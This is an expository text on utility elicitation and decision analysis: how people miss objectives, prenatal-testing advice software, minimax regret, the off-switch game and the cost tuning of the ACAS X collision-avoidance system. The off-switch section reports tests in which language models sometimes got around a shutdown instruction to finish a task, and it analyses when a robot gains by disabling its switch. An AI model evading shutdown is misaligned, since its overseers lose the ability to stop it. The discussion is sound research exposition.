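| Recognised only on the master list | 7.6 | 7.7 | 7.9 |

In each study, the students had missed more than half of the objectives they later ticked, including important ones. In the first study, 71% had failed to list at least one of their five most important objectives. In the second, the researchers waited a week before asking for rankings, so that students would be less likely to remember which objectives they had thought of themselves. This time 79% had missed at least one of their top five, and 35% had missed the one they ranked first. The internship students rated the objectives they had missed at 6.8 out of 9 for importance on average, against 7.4 for those they had listed.

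Students might have ticked extra items to seem thorough. Bond and colleagues think this unlikely, because the answers were anonymous and students would not have rated such items so highly. In the internship study, they also included an objective that no student had mentioned, mentoring other employees, and it was rated only 2.9 out of 9. They add that students matched items generously, which would make their own lists look more complete than they were. One student, for example, matched "provides an enjoyable environment" to making good networking contacts.

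However, the counts probably overstate how many separate aims the students had missed. The internship list included improving one's attractiveness for full-time jobs, enhancing one's résumé, working at a well-respected company and taking pride in a prestigious internship. A student who wanted a good job after graduation could tick all four, even if some were only means to getting that job. Bond and colleagues deliberately did not separate means from ends. Some ticks may also reflect preferences that students formed while reading the list, as Slovic and Lichtenstein's view of constructed preferences would suggest. The studies did not test whether a longer list leads to a better choice.

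Executives did no better in a real case. In 1995 Keeney interviewed twelve leaders of Seagate Software, which a disc-drive manufacturer had formed from about a dozen companies it had bought. He spent about an hour with each, prompted them with questions, and sent them their lists of objectives to correct. Combined, the lists contained 39 specific objectives in eight categories. The average executive had named 14 of them, or 36%, and only one had named more than half. When Keeney presented the combined list, the group agreed that it described what the company wanted to achieve. The 36% is weaker evidence than the students' figures, because agreeing to a list in a meeting is easier than ticking each item alone, but it supports the same conclusion.

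### How to get a fuller list

The internship students had a week to think and still missed more than half, so time did not solve the problem. Combining several people's lists works much better, and the researchers made the master lists this way. Someone choosing alone can get part of the benefit by asking friends, reading a product guide that describes features they hadn't considered, or trying an option before committing to it.

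Specific prompts also help. At Seagate, Keeney asked about the company's objectives for each group it affected, such as its customers. This is part of an approach he calls value-focused thinking, in which people work out what they want before they look at the options, then use those objectives to compare the options and invent better ones. Bond and colleagues cite a 1999 experiment by Orfelio Leon in which this approach produced more inclusive sets of objectives than starting from the alternatives.

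Similar prompts might have changed the Woodward-Clyde function. The Seagate list had categories for customers and society. None of Woodward-Clyde's ten attributes measured client satisfaction or the safety of people living below the firm's dams. The executives surely cared about both, and may have regarded them as duties not open to trade-offs. But the function would give the same score to two policies that differed only in the quality of the firm's dams.

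### Splitting an objective raises its weight

A longer list of objectives makes the weights harder to set. Martin Weber, Franz Eisenführ and Detlof von Winterfeldt reported in 1988 that people give an objective more total weight when an analyst splits it into more detailed parts. The total should stay the same, because the parts together make up the original objective.

One possible reason is that people start from roughly equal shares and adjust too little. An executive who spread weight evenly over the twelve attributes of 1972 would give base and incentive compensation together 2/12 of the weight, or 17%. If the committee had replaced base compensation with separate attributes for its three groups of staff, compensation would have had four of fourteen attributes, or 29% of the weight. Whoever draws the hierarchy can therefore shift the weights without arguing for any objective. This is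 a particular danger when officials draw the hierarchy and members of the public supply the weights.

The 1972 committee had some protection against this because it divided the weight from the top down, so financial growth had half of the total however many branches it had. But "financial growth" has no range, so the committee could not say what improvement that half represented. Nair's comparisons between definite changes in two attributes avoid that difficulty. Splitting may still affect them, and an analyst can check for this by asking about the parts together. If the weights on three kinds of raise imply that the three together are worth giving up 6 points of retained earnings, but the executive would give up only 4 for the whole package, at least one of the answers needs to change.

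## Software that asks patients for their utilities before prenatal tests

A program that advises pregnant women about prenatal tests needs a separate utility function for each patient, who may be tired and distracted, whereas Woodward-Clyde needed only one function and its executives had time to argue about it. In the late 1990s, researchers at Stanford University looked for a way to advise patients without a full interview.

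The decision concerned testing for Down's syndrome. Chorionic villus sampling (CVS) and amniocentesis could both diagnose it early in pregnancy, and both increased the risk of miscarriage. CVS carried the higher risk, but a woman could have it sooner.

Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 in every 1,000 women of a certain age are carrying a fetus with Down's syndrome, and that testing all 1,000 by amniocentesis would cause 5 miscarriages. On a scale where the birth of a healthy baby is 1 and the woman's own death is 0, one woman rates a miscarriage at 0.7, a loss of 0.3. Finding out about Down's syndrome during pregnancy rather than at birth would be worth 0.3 to her. Over 1,000 women who feel as she does, the test gains 10 × 0.3 = 3 and loses 5 × 0.3 = 1.5, so she should have it. A second woman rates a miscarriage the same, but she would continue the pregnancy whatever the result, and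 finding out early is worth only 0.05 to her. Over 1,000 women like her, the test gains 0.5 and loses 1.5, so she should refuse it.

The same totals give each woman's expected gain from the test in points, or thousandths of a unit of utility. The test raises the first woman's expected utility by 1.5 points and lowers the second's by 1 point. According to each woman's own answers, losing a point is as bad as a 1-in-1,000 chance of dying instead of having a healthy baby.

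A rule based on age alone gives both women the same advice. In *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation*, Chajewska, Koller and Parr (2000) say that clinicians had recommended testing to every woman over 35 because they used one "universal" utility function.

### Interviews with 70 women

Miriam Kuppermann, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, had collected the utilities by interviewing 70 women. Chajewska and Koller (2000) explain in *Utilities as Random Variables* that she recruited them from a counselling session for women who had not yet decided whether to have a test or which one to have. The interview covered 22 outcomes, such as a miscarriage caused by amniocentesis followed by no further pregnancy.

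A typical question for measuring a patient's utilities asks her to imagine a pill that cures a condition with some probability and otherwise kills painlessly. The interviewer varies the probability until her answer changes, then repeats the process for the next outcome. Kuppermann's interviews covered about ten outcomes an hour. The Stanford group's fuller model had 108 possible outcomes, and even the 66 left after simplification would have taken more than six hours. Interviewers told Chajewska and Koller that inconsistent answers become much more common after the first few questions.

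Keeney's independence conditions would have shortened the interview, but the women's preferences did not satisfy them. For example, a woman who has had a miscarriage will generally want to be able to conceive again, while a woman with a new baby may not care. The Stanford group instead tried to shorten the interview by using answers other women had already given.

### Sorting patients into groups

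In *Utility Elicitation as a Classification Problem* (1998), Chajewska, Getoor and colleagues used the 55 interviews with no missing answers. Their model allowed 18 strategies, such as having CVS, confirming a positive result with amniocentesis, and ending the pregnancy only if both were positive. They calculated the best strategy for each woman, then defined the distance between two women as the average of what each would lose by following the other's best strategy. In the invented example, the first woman would lose 1.5 points by going without the test and the second would lose 1 point by having it, so the distance between them is 1.25. The distance is zero if the same strategy is best for both women, even if their utilities are quite different.

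A computer grouped the women whose utility functions were closest and chose one woman's function to represent each group. It then built a tree of yes-or-no questions to assign a new patient to a group. For some questions, the patient judged whether one outcome was better than another. For others, she judged whether an outcome was better than a gamble with a fixed chance of the best outcome. Both kinds of question are easier to answer than naming an indifference probability.

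Only four of the 18 strategies were best for anyone in the database. The same four appeared at every age the researchers considered, but the number of women each one suited changed with age. A teenager would need to answer at most six questions and a 45-year-old at most five, whereas a full assessment would cover 22 outcomes. The most useful question for teenagers was how bad it would be to have a child with Down's syndrome after no test. Their chance of having such a child is very low, so only an extreme answer could justify testing. The questions for 45-year-olds were more about attitudes to abortion and miscarriage.

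The researchers also built trees from part of the database and tried them on the remaining women. The advice improved as they used more interviews, but it was less accurate for 45-year-olds, whose best strategy was more sensitive to small changes in utility. A sample of only 55 women is too small to rule out that a fifth strategy would be best for some patients. Adding up losses across a group assumes that a point means the same to every woman. The researchers met this assumption by treating death as equally bad for everyone, a convention that the interviews could not confirm.

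### What a question is worth

Two years later, Chajewska, Koller and Parr replaced the groups with a probability distribution over utilities. For a new patient, the program starts with the distribution of earlier patients' utilities, and each of her answers rules out part of it.

Uncertainty about utilities does not complicate the choice of strategy, because expected utility is a weighted sum. If P(o) is the probability of outcome o under a strategy and U(o) is its uncertain utility, then

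E[Σ P(o)U(o)] = Σ P(o)E[U(o)],

so the program can put the average utility of each outcome into the usual calculation. The average is enough for choosing a strategy, but the spread shows whether it is worth asking another question.

Suppose half of all patients are like the first woman and half like the second. If the program asks nothing, it should recommend the test, which is worth 0.5 × 1.5 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.25 points on average. If it asks which kind of patient it is advising, it can recommend the test to the first kind and no test to the second, for an average of 0.5 × 1.5 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.75 points. The question is therefore worth 0.5 points. For a younger patient, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of Down's syndrome, the test would be wrong for both kinds. The question is then worth nothing, because no answer could change the advice.

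The program calculates this value for each possible question and asks the best one. It stops when the loss it expects from ending the interview falls below a set level. Chajewska and colleagues tested it on 51 women who had completed the whole interview. They estimated the distribution from four-fifths of the women and simulated interviews with the rest, trying two stopping levels. The ranges in the table cover women of different ages.

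| | Looser stopping level | Stricter stopping level |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of questions | 2.3–3.9 | 5.9–9.0 |
| Most questions asked | 16 | 16 |
| Average loss of utility | 0.01–0.04 | 0.001–0.015 |
| Largest loss of utility | 0.28 | 0.087 |

The questions were also easier than the usual ones, because a woman is less likely to make a mistake when a gamble is far from her indifference probability. On average, the first gamble was 0.41 away from it and the second was 0.21 away.

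Chajewska and colleagues call the losses very small, but if death has a utility of 0, as in the 1998 study, an average loss of 0.01 is as bad as a 1% chance of dying, and the largest loss is as bad as a 28% chance. The stricter level looks much better, since it requires only a few more questions. Chajewska and colleagues also calculate the losses as if the recorded utilities were correct. Kuppermann had asked each woman both to rate outcomes on a line and to consider gambles, and the two methods gave very different values, so part of any apparent loss may come from errors in the original interview.

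Relying on earlier patients is riskier for unusual patients. If 90% of patients are like the first woman, the expected score is 1.25 points when the program recommends the test without asking a question and 1.35 when it asks one first. A program that deducts 0.2 points for asking will therefore not ask, and one patient in ten will get the wrong advice. Patients lose little on average, but the second woman would hardly feel consulted. Chajewska and Koller suggest asking extra questions when someone's answers look unusual, but this works only if the program has already asked enough questions to detect that.

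Looking one question ahead can also make the program stop too early. Two answers may justify a different strategy together but not separately, and each question then appears worthless. Considering every possible sequence of questions would avoid this, but the calculation is impractically large. *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems* treats the whole interview as a sequential decision and weighs the effort of answering against the improvement in advice.

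### Minimax regret

When there are no earlier patients to learn from, a program can keep the set of utility functions that fit the answers so far, without assigning them probabilities. In *A Hybrid Approach to Reasoning with Partially Elicited Preference Models*, Ha and Haddawy build such a set from comparisons between whole outcomes. People can often say which of two films they prefer even if they can't say how much they care about the director. Each comparison rules out some utility functions, and if none remain, the answers contradict each other.

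The program may then be able to discard some options. In an earlier paper, *Problem-Focused Incremental Elicitation of Multi-Attribute Utility Models* (1997), Ha and Haddawy discard any plan that does worse than another on every attribute. They prove that this is safe for additive utility functions, but show that it can fail for multiplicative ones. Suppose overall utility is the product of two attributes' utilities. A plan that yields (1, 0) or (0, 1) with equal probability averages 0.5 on each attribute, but its overall utility is always zero. A second plan yields (1/3, 1/3) half the time and each of the first plan's outcomes a quarter of the time. It would be discarded because it averages only about 0.42 on each attribute, even though its expected utility is higher, at 1/18.

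The program can choose among the remaining options by minimax regret. An option's regret under a given utility function is how much worse it is than the best option under that function. The rule is to pick the option whose largest regret is smallest.

Suppose a patient's answers so far leave three possible utility functions. Under A, she badly wants to know early. Under B, she wants to know but does not mind when. Under C, the result would make little difference to her. The figures are invented and show points relative to having no test.

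| | Value under A | Value under B | Value under C | Regret under A | Regret under B | Regret under C | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 2.5 | 0 | 4 |
| Amniocentesis | 2.5 | 2.5 | −1 | 1.5 | 0 | 1 | **1.5** |
| CVS | 4 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |

Under A, CVS is the best option at 4 points, so amniocentesis has a regret of 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. That is the most she could lose by choosing amniocentesis, so the rule recommends it.

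The program can also use the table to choose its next question. Asking whether timing matters separates A from B and C. If it does, CVS has no regret, and if it doesn't, amniocentesis has a regret of at most 1. Asking whether the result would make a difference separates C from A and B, but if the answer is yes, the smallest guaranteed regret is still 1.5. The program should therefore ask about timing. Wang and Boutilier select questions about gambles on the same principle, to reduce the largest regret in as few questions as possible.

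Minimax regret protects an unusual patient to whom averaging would give little weight, but it doesn't use evidence about how unusual she is. If 90% of patients were like C and the rest were divided equally between A and B, amniocentesis would lose 0.65 points on average. A program that used those probabilities would recommend no test, while one that used minimax regret would still recommend amniocentesis. Minimax regret is more attractive when the program has no good data on similar people, or when one large mistake would be much worse than many small ones.

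### Eliciting preferences today

Prenatal testing options have changed since Kuppermann's first interviews. Many women now start with a fetal DNA blood test, which carries no risk of miscarriage, and have an invasive test only to confirm a worrying result. Kuppermann, Norton and colleagues collected new utilities to compare testing strategies for *Preferences regarding contemporary prenatal genetic tests among women desiring testing* (2016). A program based on the old interviews would ask about a choice that many patients no longer face.

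Researchers have also applied these methods to larger problems. In *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues use minimax regret to help people choose among the feasible configurations of a product. In *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models*, Braziunas and Boutilier choose questions by their expected value in a problem with 26 variables. They assume enough independence that most questions need to mention only a few variables.

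Chatbot developers usually collect preferences before the user arrives. Benavoli and colleagues describe a process in which people choose between pairs of answers from a language model, and developers train a reward model to predict their choices. During a conversation, a chatbot can also ask what the user wants or refer to something the user said earlier. Most people would find this easier than imagining taking a pill that might kill them. But an ordinary chatbot does not keep an explicit distribution over the user's utilities, so it cannot calculate whether the user's answer to a question would change its advice. A developer could combine the two approaches by having a decision model choose which questions to ask and a language model put them into plain words.

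### When a machine should let a person decide

A patient who refuses a recommended test gives the program information about her utilities, much as an answer to a question would. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2017) applies this reasoning to machines that act on their own. A robot aims to do what is best for a person but is uncertain about that person's utility. It can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

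Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −10 otherwise. Acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits and the person knows which case it is, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The person's information is therefore worth 4, the difference between waiting and acting. If the time and attention an interruption takes are worth more than 4 to the person, the robot should not ask.

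People make mistakes, however. Suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 10 = 6 − 10e.

At *e* = 0.4 this falls to 2, the same as acting at once. If the person makes mistakes more often than that, the robot does better by acting at once.

More generally, if the action is good with probability *p*, acting is worth 20p − 10 and waiting is worth 10p − 10e. When *p* is above one half, waiting is better if *e* is below 1 − *p*. The robot should therefore defer if the person makes mistakes less often than the robot would by following its own best guess.

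| Chance that the action is good | Act at once | Wait for a person who never errs | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2 | 6 | 40% |
| 90% | 8 | 9 | 10% |
| 99% | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

A robot that is certain of the person's utility gains nothing by deferring to the person, and any chance of human error gives it a reason not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore argue that designers should build machines that are uncertain about utility. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves a related result for robots that learn utilities from people's stated preferences. If the person is fully rational, the robot never disables its off-switch. If the person's rationality is limited, deferring is worthwhile only if the robot is uncertain, but uncertainty alone is not enough, as the 60% case shows when the person errs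 45% of the time.

### Human error and wrong priors

Treating *e* as constant is unrealistic because people are more likely to notice a large mistake than a small one. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the model to arbitrary beliefs and patterns of irrationality and finds that the robot's best choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues object that it represents an irrational person as someone who picks the worst option, which few people do deliberately.

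The formula Chen and Liu use for random errors gives a more plausible answer. If the typical error size is σ = 5, a person makes the wrong choice about 12% of the time when the gains and losses are 10, and about 45% of the time when they are 1. A robot that is 60% sure of its action should then wait when the stakes are high and act when they are low, which is how most people would want an assistant to behave.

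Waiting also has value only if the person has information the robot lacks. In the example, a person with no more information than the robot would approve the action every time, so waiting would be worth 2, the same as acting. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that a robot that observes everything the person observes has no incentive to defer. It also warns that giving the person more information, or the robot less, can make the robot less willing to wait. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes another weakness, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed out themselves. A robot that can get the same information elsewhere may do best to disable the switch, get the information, and then decide. With a perfectly reliable source, that would be worth 6, more than asking a person who sometimes makes mistakes.

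The robot's probabilities may be wrong too. Suppose it puts the chance that its action is good at 90%, and the person has an error rate of 20%. It will act, because acting appears to be worth 8 and waiting 9 − 2 = 7. If the true chance is only 60%, though, acting is worth 2 and waiting would have been worth 6 − 2 = 4. The robot cannot detect this mistake from its calculation, which uses the same wrong probability.

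A designer can make the robot wait more often than its own estimates would justify. In this example, waiting loses 1 if the robot's 90% estimate is right and gains 2 if the true figure is 60%, so it is worthwhile if the designer thinks the chance of such overconfidence is more than one in three. But deferring gives a worse result when the robot is not overconfident. *The Veto Variable* cites work by Smitha Milli and colleagues, who found that a robot acting on an imperfectly rational person's underlying preferences can serve that person better than one that follows orders literally.

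### When a person cannot compare the options

A person who must choose between options she cannot compare, like the engineer with two job offers, will look inconsistent, and this can make a robot too reluctant to defer to her. Suppose the robot estimates her error rate from 100 past choices. In 60 of them she had a clear preference and made 3 mistakes. In the other 40 she could not compare the options but had to pick one, and about half of those picks will contradict any fixed ranking the robot has learned. Her error rate then appears to be 23%, when it is really 5%. A robot that is 90% sure of its action should defer to someone with an error rate of 5%, but not 23%.

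Letting people answer "I can't say", as in the railway planner, would avoid this error and also help in a clinic. The Stanford programs ask yes-or-no questions, so a woman has to answer even if she cannot say whether a miscarriage would be better or worse than the birth of a child with a serious disability.

None of this guarantees that a robot will accept being switched off, because in the off-switch game it defers only when deferring has the higher expected utility. Benavoli and colleagues describe tests by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes got around a shutdown instruction so that they could finish a task. Those models were not designed to play the off-switch game, so the tests do not show that the reasoning behind the game fails, but they do show why someone might want a firmer rule.

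Benavoli and colleagues want a shutdown order to take priority over success at the task, and they make that priority depend on what the person says. A robot that always preferred to be off would try to get someone to press the button, and one that always preferred to stay on would try to prevent it. Under their rule, the robot shuts down when the person tells it to and otherwise continues the task. It would also obey a mistaken order. In the worked example, the person loses 10 each time she stops a good action.

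## Costs in an aircraft collision avoidance system

A collision warning has to reach pilots within seconds, so the system's designers must settle the trade-offs before the aircraft takes off. Large airliners carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which tracks nearby aircraft by radio and tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Congress made it compulsory in the United States after mid-air collisions over San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 killed 226 people. Its planned successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), derives the same kinds of advice from a table of costs.

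TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. It projects both flight paths forward in straight lines, and if they come too close, it picks the direction that gives more separation. Many further rules allow for sensor errors and for pilots who don't respond as expected. *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* (2010) reports that nobody could any longer explain why some of these rules existed. Changing the rules was also slow. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) reports that a version with only a few changes took nearly six years to develop and validate.

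A gap in TCAS's rules contributed to a collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that TCAS told one pilot to climb and the other to descend, but the first pilot followed a controller's instruction to descend. Reversing the advice to the second pilot would have prevented the collision, but the rules did not allow TCAS to do that. Engineers later added a rule for that situation.

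The designers of ACAS X, at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, tried to avoid writing rules for each situation. They specified how aircraft and pilots are likely to behave and how bad various events are, and had a computer work out the advice.

### The encounter as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process represents a series of choices. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability of moving from each state to each other state under each action, and a cost for each step. "Markov" means these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the process reached that state.

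Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011), in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, begin with two aircraft that approach head-on without turning. A state consists of the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the number of seconds until they pass, and the advisory now in force, including the time left before the pilot responds. Dividing the continuous quantities into steps gives 8.7 million states. The system can stay silent, advise a climb or a descent, strengthen its advice by asking for a faster one, reverse it, or end the alert. Both aircraft change vertical speed at random, except that a pilot who receives a first advisory starts to follow it after exactly five seconds. The model has these costs:

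| Event | Cost |
|---|---|
| Near mid-air collision | 1 |
| First alert | 0.01 |
| Reversed advice | 0.01 |
| Strengthened advice | 0.009 |
| Each second without an alert | −0.0001 |

A near mid-air collision normally means that two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. A small negative cost acts as a reward that makes it worthwhile to end an alert once the danger has passed.

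Dynamic programming finds the best action in every state by working backwards from the moment when the aircraft pass. In an example with invented probabilities, the system can alert 20 or 10 seconds beforehand, and the calculation starts with the later decision. If the aircraft are then on course to pass close together, staying silent leads to a near-collision 30% of the time, for an expected cost of 0.30. Alerting reduces that probability to 2%, for an expected cost of 0.03 (0.01 for the alert plus 0.02 for the remaining risk). The system should therefore alert, and the expected cost of reaching that state is 0.03. If the aircraft are on course to pass well apart, the system should stay silent, for an expected cost of 0.

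At 20 seconds, an alert would reduce the chance of a near-collision to 0.1%, so it costs 0.011. If the system waits, there is a 25% chance that the aircraft will be on a close course ten seconds later, so waiting costs 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075, and the system should wait. If the chance of a close course were 50%, waiting would cost 0.015 and the system should alert at once.

The general rule, ignoring the small reward for silence, is the same calculation repeated for every state:

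J_k(s) = min over a of [C(s, a) + Σ T(s, a, s′) J_{k−1}(s′)].

Here J_k(s) is the lowest expected cost from state s with k steps to go, C(s, a) is the immediate cost of action a, and T(s, a, s′) is the probability that the action leads to state s′. The sum is an expected utility with its sign reversed, like the delivery robot's, except that the number for each outcome comes from the previous round of the calculation.

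A single processor could fill in the whole table in under a minute. In flight, the system only has to look up the cost of each action once a second. Because its sensors are imprecise, it averages each action's cost over the states the aircraft might be in, weighted by their probabilities, and picks the action with the lowest average.

Some of the resulting advice surprised people who had worked on TCAS for years. When two level aircraft are at nearly the same altitude, the optimised system delays its alert until it is clearer which one will be higher, because it might have to reverse early advice. The first model also never alerts in the last five seconds, because pilots in the model cannot respond in time. Real pilots sometimes respond faster, so the error was in the model's probabilities rather than its costs. The designers later gave the model a range of response times.

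### What an alert is worth

If we treat the costs as von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, an alert that is sure to happen is exactly as bad as a 1% chance of a near mid-air collision. A system with only one chance to alert should therefore do so when the alert cuts the probability of a near mid-air collision by more than one percentage point. A system that can alert later has to compare alerting now with waiting. In the invented example, alerting at 20 seconds rather than never would cut the probability from 7.5% to 0.1%, but waiting was still better.

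At one moment in a simulated encounter described by Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos, advising a descent had an expected cost of 0.012, staying silent 0.013 and advising a climb 0.020, so the system advised a descent. The 0.001 difference between advising a descent and staying silent equals a tenth of the cost of an alert, or the expected cost of a 1-in-1,000 chance of a near-collision. The aircraft passed with 396 feet of vertical separation. In the same encounter, TCAS advised a climb and then reversed it, and the aircraft passed with 94 feet between them.

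They also simulated a million head-on encounters, which they had set up to be unusually dangerous.

| | Optimised system | TCAS |
|---|---|---|
| Near mid-air collisions | 3 | 169 |
| Alerts | 690,406 | 994,317 |
| Strengthened advisories | 92,946 | 40,470 |
| Reversals | 9,569 | 197,315 |

The optimised system was far safer, but the added safety accounts for only a small part of the reduction in its total cost. Preventing 166 near-collisions lowers the total by 166, while issuing 303,911 fewer alerts lowers it by 3,039 and making 187,746 fewer reversals lowers it by another 1,877. Anyone who thinks preventing near-collisions was the most important improvement should want a lower cost for alerts.

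An alert's cost relative to a crash differs from its cost relative to a near-collision, because aircraft that come within 100 feet of each other may still miss. If one near-collision in ten ended in a crash, and only crashes mattered, an alert would cost a thousandth as much as a crash.

### Choosing costs by their results

Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos say they chose these costs "somewhat arbitrarily". They varied the alert cost from 0 to 1, simulated 100,000 encounters for each value they tried, and plotted safety against the frequency of alerts. They did not ask pilots or passengers what chance of a near-collision would be as bad as an alert. A designer can use the plotted curve to find the fewest alerts that meet a required level of safety, or the greatest safety at an acceptable rate of alerts. The designer then sets the alert cost to the value that produces that point on the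 curve.

A more realistic test used encounters generated from nine months of radar data. One version of the system was designed for the worst case among several assumptions about how erratically aircraft fly. Raising its alert cost from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the number of encounters with an alert from 9,630 to 8,310 out of every 10,000, but increased near-collisions from about 3 to 29. The change therefore avoided about 50 alerts for each additional near-collision. A regulator may find it easier to reject that trade-off than to say how a certain alert compares with a 1% chance of a near-collision, although both judgments weigh alerts against near-collisions.

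Holland and colleagues later tuned many costs together, producing nine versions of ACAS X in fifteen months. They simulated each version, listed its problems, and changed the costs that seemed responsible. They required ACAS X to match or beat TCAS on every measure. The first three versions alerted less often than TCAS but gave more disruptive instructions to climb or descend. The designers therefore raised the general cost of alerts and added a cost that grew with the difference between the advised vertical speed and the current one.

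The first version also reversed its advice nearly five times as often as TCAS. In one simulated encounter it made ten reversals in 21 seconds and still did not resolve the conflict. The designers raised the cost of a reversal and made the cost of any further reversal infinite.

An infinite cost for a second reversal cannot come from a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function. It violates continuity, because no reduction in collision risk would be large enough to justify the reversal. In effect, the designers had put a hand-written rule back into the system. The rule is understandable, since pilots who hear a string of contradictory commands may stop following any of them, but it would also forbid a second reversal that would prevent a crash.

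### Simulations and flight tests

Engineers measure a system's safety by its risk ratio, the probability of a near-collision with the system divided by the probability without it. Holland and colleagues estimated a ratio of 3.60% for TCAS and 1.48% for the ninth version of ACAS X, a reduction of 59%. ACAS X also issued at most half as many alerts as TCAS and about a third as many reversals. It strengthened its advisories 6% more often, because it starts with the least disruptive advisory that seems safe and issues a stronger one only if the aircraft keep getting closer.

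The results depended on how well the model represented the airspace. In tests by Kochenderfer and colleagues, an earlier version of ACAS X issued over a third more advisories than TCAS to aircraft approaching parallel runways. The model did not include these approaches, in which aircraft intentionally fly close together. The designers made a separate table for them.

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) scheduled a flight test of twelve kinds of encounter for August 2013 to check the simulations and the hardware. A flight test can show whether the system works as designed, but it can't include enough encounters to measure how often the system prevents a collision. The 59% figure therefore depends on simulated aircraft and pilots.

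### Is tuning a good way to set costs?

Tuning lets people judge behaviour they can see. A pilot who does not know what cost to assign to a reversal can still recognise that ten reversals in 21 seconds are unacceptable. In this respect tuning is a form of elicitation, similar to Keeney showing Nair what his scaling constants implied. Tuning can also expose problems that nobody would have thought to ask about, and the designers can generate a new table much faster than they could rewrite the rules of TCAS.

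A tuned cost may not measure how bad an event is. When Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos extended their model to three dimensions, they reduced the cost of an alert from 0.01 to 0.001. They probably did this to make the new model behave well, not because pilots had come to mind alerts less. If so, researchers should not copy the number into another model or cite it as a measure of what pilots want.

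Tuning also fixes only the faults that testers find. Holland and colleagues had more than 100,000 recorded encounters and inspected hundreds individually. Two sets of costs can produce the same advice in every encounter inspected but different advice in a rare one. The costs may also leave out distinctions that matter to the designers. Analysts usually focus more on near-collisions that a system causes than on those it fails to prevent, but the 2011 table has the same cost for both.

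According to the fact sheet *Airborne Collision Avoidance System X*, the objectives came from "system experts and operational users". Passengers bear much of the risk but had no comparable part in setting the balance between safety and alerts. The requirement to do at least as well as TCAS gives them some protection, since it rules out reducing alerts by allowing more collisions than before. Meeting it doesn't show that the balance is right, because passengers might prefer a safety gain larger than 59%, even with more alerts.

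Sunberg, Kochenderfer and Pavone (2016) acknowledge that regulators are often, and "sometimes rightly", wary of systems produced directly by optimisation, because such systems seem complex and unpredictable. As a compromise, they propose using dynamic programming only to adjust the parameters of a simpler method. Engineers who tune rewards for self-driving cars face similar problems and have far more kinds of situation to check.

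### Certification and deployment in 2026

ACAS X has several versions, including Xa for airliners, Xu for unmanned aircraft and Xp for small aircraft and helicopters. US law still requires airliners to carry TCAS rather than ACAS Xa. Congress became more interested in ACAS X after an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Washington in January 2025, killing 67 people. Autonomy Global's *ACAS X Takes Aviation Safety to a Higher Level* (2025) argues that ACAS X might have prevented the accident.

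The ALERT Act, a bill that the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee (2026) summarized in March 2026, would require many aircraft to upgrade to ACAS Xa. An advisory committee would first consider how long certification was likely to take, given the system's technical complexity. According to the House Armed Services Committee's summary, the advisory committee would also consider deadlines for certifying ACAS Xa and fitting it to existing aircraft, as well as expected changes to the technical standards.

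The House passed the ALERT Act in April, but the Senate had its own bill. On 7 December, congressional leaders announced a compromise called the ROTOR Act. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) reports that it would require the FAA to develop a plan for advancing ACAS X. Both chambers still had to vote on it.

### When can step rewards represent preferences?

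ACAS X adds up the costs of separate steps, but pilots and passengers care about how a whole flight goes. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that a sum over steps can still express goals of this kind. His reward hypothesis is that all goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a single reward signal.

Bowling and colleagues worked out exactly when the hypothesis is true. They start with a person's preferences among lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of steps. If the preferences meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, some utility function u on whole histories represents them. They add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to divide that utility into rewards for single steps.

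In the simplest case, let t be a single step, and let A and B be two ways a history might continue. The axiom requires an even chance of "t, then A" or "B alone" to be exactly as good as an even chance of "t, then B" or "A alone". Both gambles give the same chances of t, A and B, and differ only in which continuation comes with t. The two coin tosses for Woodward-Clyde's attributes tested for an additive function in the same way. In terms of utility, the axiom means that

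u(t, A) + u(B) = u(t, B) + u(A), so u(t, A) − u(A) = u(t, B) − u(B).

The difference that t makes to the utility is therefore the same whatever comes next. This difference is the reward for t, written r(t), so u(t, A) = r(t) + u(A). The same reasoning applies to each step of A, so the utility of the whole history is a sum of rewards.

The full axiom also allows each step to scale the importance of everything after it by a factor γ(t). The even chances become 1/(1 + γ(t)) for the history that includes t and γ(t)/(1 + γ(t)) for the one that does not, and the result is

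u(t, A) = r(t) + γ(t)·u(A).

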